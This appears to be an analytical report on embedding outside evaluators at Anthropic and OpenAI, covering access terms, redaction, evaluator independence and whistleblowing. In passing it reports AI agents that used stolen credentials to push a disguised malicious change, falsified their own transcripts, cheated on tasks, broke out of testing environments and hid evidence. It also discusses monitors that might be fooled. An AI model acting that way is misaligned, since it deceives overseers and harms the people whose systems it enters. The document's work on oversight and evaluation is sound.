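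METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. If only that part counts towards the threshold of two, the estimate falls to about 1.8, but the range is wide enough that Anthropic could have been above or below the threshold.

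In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An evaluator without internal data would have struggled to make this case, because some of the best evidence came from models the public had never seen.

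However, readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

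The assessment went out of date in one respect a few days later, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and decided that it didn't trigger the threshold. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* argues that Anthropic couldn't be confident of this after METR's estimate. But by his account, the estimate referred to a different internal model, and METR had tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released version. He thinks the models were similar enough for the estimate to be relevant. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether Mythos 5.2 triggered the threshold.

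At least eight of the 11 weeks came before Anthropic announced employee-like access on 15 October, so this was not really a test of that access.

### What presence makes possible

The clearest advantage of working inside a company is that evaluators can test its live systems. A developer could build a copy of its monitoring system for a remote evaluator, but Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that the evaluator would have trouble verifying that the copy matched the original. Developers constantly give their models new tools and permissions, so even an accurate copy might soon be out of date. An evaluator on the premises can also test a proposed fix under realistic conditions, if the engagement lasts long enough for the developer to produce one.

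Evaluators who work with the records every day are more likely to notice that some are missing. At OpenAI, the researchers compared messages with transcripts and asked how the company had selected them. A remote evaluator could have asked the same questions, but a company can more easily share sensitive data in a room it controls.

Talking to staff can also correct mistakes that nobody knew to ask about. The external researchers at OpenAI saw the word "PHASEONE" throughout the messages and assumed it meant a phase of one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the mistake might have appeared in the published report.

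Evaluators sometimes need the company's help to investigate a surprising finding. The researchers had the 1.2 million entries that looked like messages, but another 18.8 million files and directories had come from the same place. They examined this second set with an OpenAI researcher and confirmed that it didn't look like intentional communication. Most of it seemed related to cheating on cyber tasks.

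None of this helps much with records that the evaluator doesn't suspect exist. The researchers could request another dataset when a message or a member of staff gave them a reason. If a separate group of agents had caused trouble on a system that nobody mentioned, the transcripts the researchers had might have contained no trace of it. Employee-level access would help, since evaluators could browse the company's systems without naming each dataset they wanted, but an ordinary employee doesn't know everything that happens in a large company.

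### Using AI to read the records

Most of the transcripts from OpenAI were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was three million, the whole set came to 3.9 billion, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about a century of full-time work to finish. At the highest limit OpenAI allowed, GPT-5.6 Sol could in principle have read it all in about ten minutes. METR says a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

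But the AI agents were often poor investigators. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and failed to highlight the most important findings.

The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had another AI agent review the case, it suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

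A more basic problem was that METR relied partly on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the incident, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on that same model. METR didn't catch the model lying, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

These problems make METR's counts less reliable than its conclusions from passages that the researchers read themselves, which are fairly safe. For example, METR's figure of roughly 7% of transcripts comes from an AI search that found 96 instances of agents falsifying parts of their own transcripts. The search missed several cases that the researchers already knew about, so the true figure is probably higher. If the search caught only 60% of cases, there would have been 160, or about 12% of the transcripts.

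Searches can also return false positives. When METR used an AI to search for agents that had considered alerting a human, the AI returned ten examples, of which only three to six were real.

For some questions, the researchers searched only 10 to 30 transcripts to save time. If they found no examples of what they were looking for in 30 random transcripts, it could still appear in up to about 10% of all transcripts.

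Evaluators could measure the AI's error rate by reading a small random sample of transcripts themselves and comparing their answers with the AI's. They could also use a model from another company, though a developer may not want a rival's model processing its transcripts. An open-weight model running on the developer's own computers would avoid that objection, but it would be less capable.

Even a better analyst needs accurate records of what agents did. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their actions.

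### How much work this takes

The two exercises on monitoring and the Hugging Face investigation took very little labour for the attention they received. At five working days a week, Rein spent about 15 days at Anthropic, he and Kaufman spent about 30 between them at OpenAI, and the Hugging Face team spent at most 18. The total is at most about 63 days, or about a quarter of one full-time employee's working year. This excludes preparation and writing, but it helps explain why each engagement covered so little of the company.

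Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessments covering at least three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. They also want detailed public reports at least once a quarter. Assigning one full-time evaluator to each area at five developers would take 15 people, about 60 times the labour of those three engagements.

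Developers would have to vet the evaluators and provide devices, workspaces and sometimes escorts. Much of this resembles what they already do for new employees. Charnock, Williams and colleagues expect the burden to be relatively greater for evaluators, because few organisations are qualified to do the work and those that are may have to take staff away from testing models before release.

METR, at least, probably finds it harder to recruit people with the right skills than to raise money. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Rein worked on the monitors at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which presumably made him better at the job the second time. But this kind of overlap also makes developers worry about their trade secrets, as The Straits Times reports.

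Having evaluators work on the premises continuously would save some effort. METR and OpenAI reached their agreement for the Hugging Face investigation the day the researchers arrived, and the researchers spent part of their six days learning how the data was organised. A team already working there would have known some of this, and could have started before the agents had another week to tamper with the evidence.

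## Who chooses the evaluators, sets their scope and controls publication

An evaluator's contract determines much of what an embedded assessment can find. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated several of these contracts after publicly promising evaluators generous terms. The agreed terms vary widely, even between contracts with the same company.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. According to a Reuters investigation of the negotiations that followed, carried by The Indian Express, Amodei said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that day that his company would do the same, and promised evaluators "employee-like access"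 to its internal systems. A few days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

Both companies could keep these promises and still remove a lot from a report. A company can give up editorial control, which is the power to decide what a report concludes and whether it is published, and keep the right to redact specified information. Redacting a customer's name does little harm. But if the company alone decides what counts as confidential, it can remove the evidence for a conclusion it can't change.

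*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which Anthropic published on 18 September, describes the evaluators' job in more detail. Embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. They could then verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments. This is a demanding standard because it covers the company's conduct as well as its models' capabilities.

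### The negotiations over publication

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, more than three weeks after the pledges. The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

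Neither company flatly denied the report. Anthropic said it wasn't accurate to describe *all* of its discussions as seeking significant control. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

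OpenAI's reply leaves open how much it can remove. Reuters saw an existing contract between an AI company and an evaluator that can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely ask this of the firms they work with, but in an evaluation the confidential information may include the facts that determine how dangerous a model is. By withholding consent, the company could keep those facts out of the published report without needing a veto over all of it.

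The companies also discussed having their employees observe embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, as further protections. The ban seems reasonable for individuals, but it would be much more damaging if it applied to whole organisations, because so few are qualified to do this work. Under such a rule, METR would have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

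A company can also influence a report without using a contractual right. METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said the report lost nothing important to their conclusions beyond what OpenAI redacted. But they also said that, when making judgment calls about drafting and redaction, they considered the risk that developers would stop inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

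Evaluators had tried to set their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September, signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories called for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation may be the hardest to put into a contract, since a company that dislikes a report can choose another evaluator next time.

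### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced the terms it had reached with METR. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

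Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. These exclusions are understandable, but any of them could hide something important. If a model misbehaves while working for a customer, the record may be customer data. If the company's lawyers investigate a security breach, the frankest account of what went wrong may be privileged. Some architectures could let a model do more of its reasoning in a form nobody can read, and METR has relied heavily on reading models' reasoning.

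CNA describes the agreement's three excluded categories as information METR can't see, while UA.News describes them as information Anthropic can ask METR to remove from its reports. The second arrangement would be much better for readers, because METR could take a secret fact into account in its conclusions even if it couldn't publish that fact.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic wouldn't be able to silence METR. That holds for METR's conclusions, but readers may still see little of the evidence behind them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its November assessment of AI research. In a statement carried by NDTV, METR said its report under the new arrangement will describe the scope, access and other limits of its work, which should at least show readers where the evidence is weak.

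Anthropic is developing a three-tier system for external evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less access but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier. The company has a good reason to check SecureBio's review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons before publication, since the review might contain details that would help someone make a weapon. But a right to redact those details would be enough. A right to approve the report also lets the company block criticism that would harm only its reputation.

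Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. Building trust gradually with a new evaluator makes sense, but it makes SecureBio's future access and freedom to publish depend on the company whose work it is judging. SecureBio did publish its pilot review of the previous report, so the approval requirement hasn't kept its work secret.

Anthropic has named Accenture's Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty will test models and their safeguards, try to provoke bad behaviour, and assess whether models behave as intended. When Anthropic announced the partnership, the companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings. In October, Anthropic said that all its other evaluator partnerships were at an earlier stage than METR's, with more limited access and publication rights. It was also in early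 talks with Hugging Face.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent, meaning they shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this test fairly well, since its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as UK AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. However, METR depends on developers for access, and its donors presumably support it partly because it has that access. Losing access could therefore reduce METR's funding even though no developer pays it.

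Accenture's position is more complicated because it has business ties to Anthropic. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year, in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. This is planned investment, not Faculty's fee. They were already business partners, and in December 2025 they announced that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on Claude, Anthropic's model, to help clients use it.

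Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in businesses trusting Claude. If Faculty found a serious safety problem, publishing it could hurt another part of the group. Faculty would also have reasons not to hide the problem. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, and a scandal over a hidden problem would be expensive for Accenture. Still, readers would need to know how much Accenture earns from work involving Claude, and whether anyone responsible for that income can influence Faculty's findings.

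Critics quoted by Tom's Hardware compare the problem to conflicts of interest in accounting, where the company under audit pays the auditor. Some think only government regulation would solve it. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

OpenAI has given external assessors either funding or subsidised computing power, according to Stan Ventures' summary of the company's earlier terms. OpenAI says payment never depends on whether the results are positive. This important safeguard covers only the current contract, so an evaluator who wants another may still worry that a harsh report will hurt their chances.

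Two of OpenAI's new assessors have other relevant ties. One is Apollo Research, which will assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their developers' control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its earlier work with OpenAI testing training methods meant to prevent scheming. That work should help Apollo know where to look, but could make it harder for Apollo to conclude that the methods were inadequate. Apollo also develops monitoring products, so a finding that AI companies need better monitoring could help its business.

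The other is Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Citing The Information, thezvi writes that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it might become an acquisition target again and may not want to upset a potential buyer.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The company set different questions and conditions for each.

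| Assessor | Question and length | Records and models | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert control, and would anyone detect it? Six people for four months | Relevant code, datasets, training results and checkpoints | Authorised staff selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | Two public reports; OpenAI can redact supporting evidence |
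| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Samples of checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records | Subject to agreed access arrangements | Own findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests after training good enough? Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, test results and safety documents | Researchers approved in advance | Can't publish results about models used only internally |
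| Goodfire | Can study of a model's internals help monitor and correct training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Its researchers will work inside OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR can choose what to investigate within the reinforcement learning run it is studying, in which a model receives rewards for successful behaviour. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement was less expansive than METR's own proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. Mother Jones reports that METR had said it would ideally have access to code and infrastructure for its experiments comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of the company's monitors, but they haven't settled its scope.

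Apollo's access is detailed but narrowly defined. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can see the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and available reasoning, and can query intermediate checkpoints. This access is good for finding out whether training rewarded bad behaviour. However, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI must agree to the models, periods and questions Apollo examines. Apollo must also go through OpenAI to follow up on confidential information.

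Under these limits, finding a problem is more conclusive than finding none. One claim Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear attempt would disprove this even if Apollo saw only a small part of OpenAI's records, but finding no attempts in that part wouldn't prove it. Suppose a company has used an internal model for ten months, and the model tried once, at a random time in that period, to disable a monitor. An evaluator who can examine only three of those months has a 70% chance of missing the attempt, even with a perfect search. If the company knows about the attempt and picks the months, it could leave out the one in which the attempt happened, raising that chance to 100%.

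EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's limits on access could leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo might still find a problem during the pilot, but a reassuring result would warrant caution.

OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold or redact information simply because it is unfavourable, but outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps to this, since a damaging fact may also be a trade secret. The attestation rule for what staff say raises a similar problem. These problems make Apollo's right to explain its limitations particularly valuable. Apollo has promised to describe the questions it couldn't assess and how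 any redactions affect its conclusions.

Goodfire's work is less like an audit. It may make OpenAI's models safer by helping researchers correct problems during training, but its findings go mainly to OpenAI, and Goodfire might end up judging models it helped improve. So it makes little sense to count Goodfire as a fourth independent check.

### How far the agreements fall short

The agreements are temporary, cover selected records and restrict whom some assessors can speak to, so they don't give assessors employee-like access. Mother Jones also reports that in many cases OpenAI approves individual members of the research teams. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the published terms support the magazine's main criticism.

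Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access had "very narrow scopes", that only two groups seemed allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had fired, called Altman's public promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, so he knew how such work operated, but he also had a recent grievance against the company. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said he had watched evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access. He said that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer.

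OpenAI points to the lack of established standards and says it designed the arrangements to balance access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was providing deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying it matches access to what each evaluation needs.

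This principle is reasonable for some questions. To find out whether a training run rewarded deception, Apollo needs the rewards and transcripts much more than Slack. But an evaluator studying whether managers respond properly to warnings would learn a lot from Slack and from unplanned conversations. None of the first four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. Transluce's planned work in 2027 comes closest, because it will cover how test results affect decisions to release models.

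Apollo also accepted less access than it had asked for. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks before the agreements, argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo now calls its limited pilot a first step. Accepting may well have been sensible, since Apollo will learn more inside OpenAI than it would have by refusing. But OpenAI can now tell the public that it has embedded evaluators, so it has less reason to offer the next group better terms.

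OpenAI's agreements still go well beyond some of its earlier practice. Before these agreements, OpenAI said, outside teams used their own methods to assess particular capabilities, starting with early versions of GPT-4. Apollo and METR will now examine how a model developed during training, which a test of a nearly finished model can't show.

### How the terms compare with proposed standards

The table below compares three of the agreements with the continuous assessments that Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend. It also uses Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels rise from AAL-1, which involves time-limited audits of a system, to AAL-4, which involves continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

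| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Charnock, Williams and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and practices | One chapter of a risk report | Four claims about subversion | Monitoring, agents' permissions and security, and alignment |
| Access | Roughly that of internal risk teams, with three exclusions | Limited information for a narrow investigation | Agreed records, models and periods | More on request, unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse |
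| Time | Employee-like access announced in October 2026 | One review at a time | Four months | Continuous |
| Publication | No veto; METR can dispute redactions | Needs approval | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can redact evidence | Detailed reports at least quarterly |
| Place on the AAL scale | Above the bottom, but well short of AAL-4 | Near AAL-1 | Near AAL-1, with unusually good records | Closer to AAL-4 in duration |

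The last row is a rough comparison, since the companies and evaluators haven't assigned these levels themselves. METR's terms come closest to the proposal because its staff can explore Anthropic's systems without asking for each record. But six people can read only a small part of what a large company produces, and they would struggle to rule out deliberate deception when some categories of information are closed to them.

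The table also shows why readers learn little from the labels "embedded" and "independent". SecureBio could have entirely independent funding and still need permission to publish. Apollo has more publication rights than SecureBio but less access than METR. A useful announcement would give the scope and terms of each assessment, not just the number of organisations involved.

### When the developer chooses the evaluator

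The companies chose all these evaluators themselves, which can bias the results even if every candidate is honest. Suppose four evaluators would each estimate the risk of a serious safety failure at a company. Their estimates are correct on average, at 20%, but vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the company chose an evaluator at random, the expected estimate would be 20%. If it could identify and choose the most lenient of the four, the expected estimate would be about 15%.

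In practice, the bias would probably be smaller because a company can't know the result in advance, though it could learn from previous reports which evaluators are strict. OpenAI doesn't seem to have chosen purely for leniency, as METR had recently published serious findings about its agents. thezvi criticised the terms but thought all four organisations were good choices.

The choice of scope can matter more than the choice of evaluator. For example, OpenAI could invite its strictest critic to examine a well-run training project but leave its security procedures out of scope. The critic might do excellent work and still produce a reassuring report, even if the most serious problems were in security.

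The industry generally treats the choice of evaluators, their scope and what gets published as the developer's decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, says developers may engage outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. It suggests considering the model, how people will use it, its risks and the assessor's qualifications. These considerations are sensible, but each developer decides how they apply to its own models.

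Google and Meta have accepted outside assessment through METR's Frontier Risk Report, a single exercise that gave METR less access than it now has at Anthropic. UA.News lists Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia among the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It doesn't list Microsoft. Signatories commit to independent evaluation, but readers would still need to know which evaluators each company had admitted and on what terms.

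### What laws and agreements require

Laws can require an evaluation without changing who controls it. The main requirements in Europe and the United States vary in how demanding they are, but they generally leave developers to find their own evaluators.

- **The EU Code of Practice** lets signatories go without independent evaluators only if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched properly and can't find anyone qualified. Otherwise the developer chooses the evaluator, who has to meet the Code's standards.
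- **Illinois' SB 315** makes an outside audit an annual duty, which takes away the option of having none, but the developer still hires the auditor.
- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they approach the use of outside assessors and how far such assessors were involved in evaluating a new model. This is a duty to disclose, so the law leaves the company free to choose an evaluator or do without one.
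- **The White House accord** lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. It is only a page long and doesn't explain how companies should carry out the reviews, as The Indian Express reports. President Trump called it "morally binding".

OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. This may be true, because the accord sets no minimum level of access. Its description of independent evaluation is so loose that it could cover both Goodfire's work for OpenAI's own researchers and METR's work at Anthropic.

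A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning evaluators from an approved list and paying them from a common fund. In an experiment in India, similar changes led pollution auditors to report more truthfully. AI companies would probably object that few evaluators understand their systems and that an assigned one might leak secrets. The regulator could address the concern about leaks by letting a company reject an evaluator for a stated security reason, as long as the company couldn't choose the replacement.

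Even an independently assigned evaluator would need adequate access. If the law required an annual audit but let the company decide which records to provide, the auditor could spend a year checking only documents the company had selected. The choice of evaluator and the choice of records both affect what readers learn, so a law that took only one of them away from the developer would solve only part of the problem.

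### Lessons from resident inspectors

Anthropic compares METR's position to that of bank examiners, who work permanently inside some of the largest banks. This is a good comparison for daily access. An examiner who is always there can follow a problem as it develops and speak to the people responsible before they have time to prepare.

But bank examiners work for regulators, which have legal powers over the banks, so they don't rely on an invitation. METR is a private organisation, and Anthropic had to agree to its presence. METR can criticise the company publicly, but it can't order the company to fix a monitor or delay a model.

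Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks, by contrast, have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expected METR's researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. This may be too pessimistic, since they can use AI to search the records, but somebody still has to decide what to look for and check the results.

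The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at operating nuclear power plants. They can walk around a plant and watch work in progress without relying on managers to report problems. An evaluator inside an AI company could similarly look through live alerts or join a meeting about an incident. The comparison has limits because an AI company's work, unlike a nuclear plant's, isn't confined to one site. The company can start thousands of agents in a data centre far from the evaluator's desk.

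Evaluators who spend a long time at a company can become less independent. They get to know the staff and start to see problems from the company's point of view, and they may hope to work there one day. Knowing the company can help, because an evaluator who understands why a procedure exists is less likely to misjudge it. But the same evaluator may stop noticing that a temporary exception has lasted for a year.

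This has been a concern in banking. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. In his 2009 report, Beim described supervisors who were too deferential to the banks they oversaw. One person told him they had seen this happen within three weeks of starting the job. These supervisors had the legal authority that METR lacks, so legal authority alone doesn't protect independence.

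Regulators rotate inspectors to reduce the risk that they become too comfortable with the companies they inspect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. AI companies change much faster than nuclear plants, so an AI evaluator might become too comfortable well before then. However, moving evaluators every few months would waste much of what they had learned.

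A compromise would be to replace a third of the team every six months. Each person would then stay for about 18 months, and the newest members could learn from colleagues while questioning their assumptions. The evaluator's organisation could also ask someone who has never worked at the company to review the team's conclusions, and could bar team members from taking a job at the company for a year after they leave the team. METR could adopt these rules more easily if more people could do the work.

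## What staff and authorities disclose without the developer's arrangement

Whatever a developer's contract with an evaluator says, an engineer can resign and talk to a newspaper, and a state attorney general can issue a subpoena (a legal order to hand over evidence). Information that gets out in these ways is valuable because the company didn't choose it, but it still reflects the choices of whoever disclosed or demanded it. People who speak up are rarely typical of the staff, and an authority that demands records usually suspects a problem already.

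| Route | Who speaks | What outsiders can check | What protects the speaker | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Former staff, and some current staff | Claims that match documents or that the company later admits | For former staff, no longer needing the job, unless an exit agreement binds them | Those with the strongest objections speak, and what they know goes out of date |
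| Anonymous accounts to journalists | Mostly current staff | Emails and messages the journalist has seen | The journalist's promise not to name them | Readers hear only about the messages the source kept |
| Reports to authorities | Staff who suspect danger or lawbreaking | The authority can demand records | Whistleblower law, for some people and subjects | Legal definitions decide what staff report |
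| Outside security research | Researchers who find a flaw | The flaw itself, by repeating the attack | The company's rules for reporting bugs | Misses whatever nobody can reach from outside |
| Compelled evidence | The company's lawyers, or witnesses under oath | Original records and sworn testimony | Laws against punishing witnesses | Narrow answers, from which the authority quotes what helps its case |

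### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. One of them, Jan Leike, had co-led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power. No test of a model could have revealed this, but Leike gave no figures, so outsiders couldn't tell from his complaint how far OpenAI had fallen short of the promise.

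Some of the others said much less. A possible reason became public soon afterwards, when Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI.

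Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been in its documents. The company then released most former employees from the ban on criticism. Nobody disputed that the clause had existed, and people argued mainly about whether OpenAI would have used it and what its leaders knew. Even an unused clause can keep people quiet, so before the release, an outsider couldn't tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or had signed an agreement not to criticize the company.

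In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections weren't enough because these focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated. They asked companies for four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks
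- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The second commitment could have made an external evaluator one of the official places to take a concern.

Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft disputed this, then confirmed it after the article came out. Even full access to GPT-4's weights would not have let an evaluator discover the unapproved test.

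Even an outside investigation may not give staff a safe way to speak. After OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to share relevant information with the investigators. Readers need to know that to judge how far to trust the finding.

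### Warnings and resignations in 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. These statements show what some well-informed people fear, but reveal little about what any company does day to day. Coxon was reacting partly to METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, so his resignation doesn't independently confirm what METR found.

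Two OpenAI employees disclosed that months before the attack, they had emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reproduces the New York Times story that reported this.

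The reporters saw the messages, so there is little doubt that the employees gave the warnings, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response rests only on the employees' word. It is also unclear whether the monitoring they wanted would have stopped the attack. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright and says so in the article. A company spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that OpenAI took such concerns seriously but recognised "a need to move faster".

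OpenAI's own technical report supports part of the story. According to the description of the report in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. One possible reason, based on the employees' emails, is that executives were worried about the release schedule.

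On 31 August, OpenAI answered a letter from Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a second letter, which twenty House Democrats led by Casar sent on 29 October. According to that letter, OpenAI's August reply left out the warnings. The omission doesn't make the reply false, but without the two employees, Casar would have had no reason to notice it.

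Outsiders sometimes find evidence without help from staff. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. One of Hacktron's researchers said this could have given him full access to employees' Slack messages. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that Hacktron had gone to such lengths, but he later apologised and OpenAI paid a $6,500 reward. In September, the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private chats on a compromised device. Its researcher said the report had stalled until he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI directly.

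This evidence is unusually easy to check because the company can try the attack itself. It also gives some evidence of how a developer handles unwelcome news. But neither flaw shows whether OpenAI can contain its own models, because a company could have excellent defences against hackers and still not monitor its agents.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

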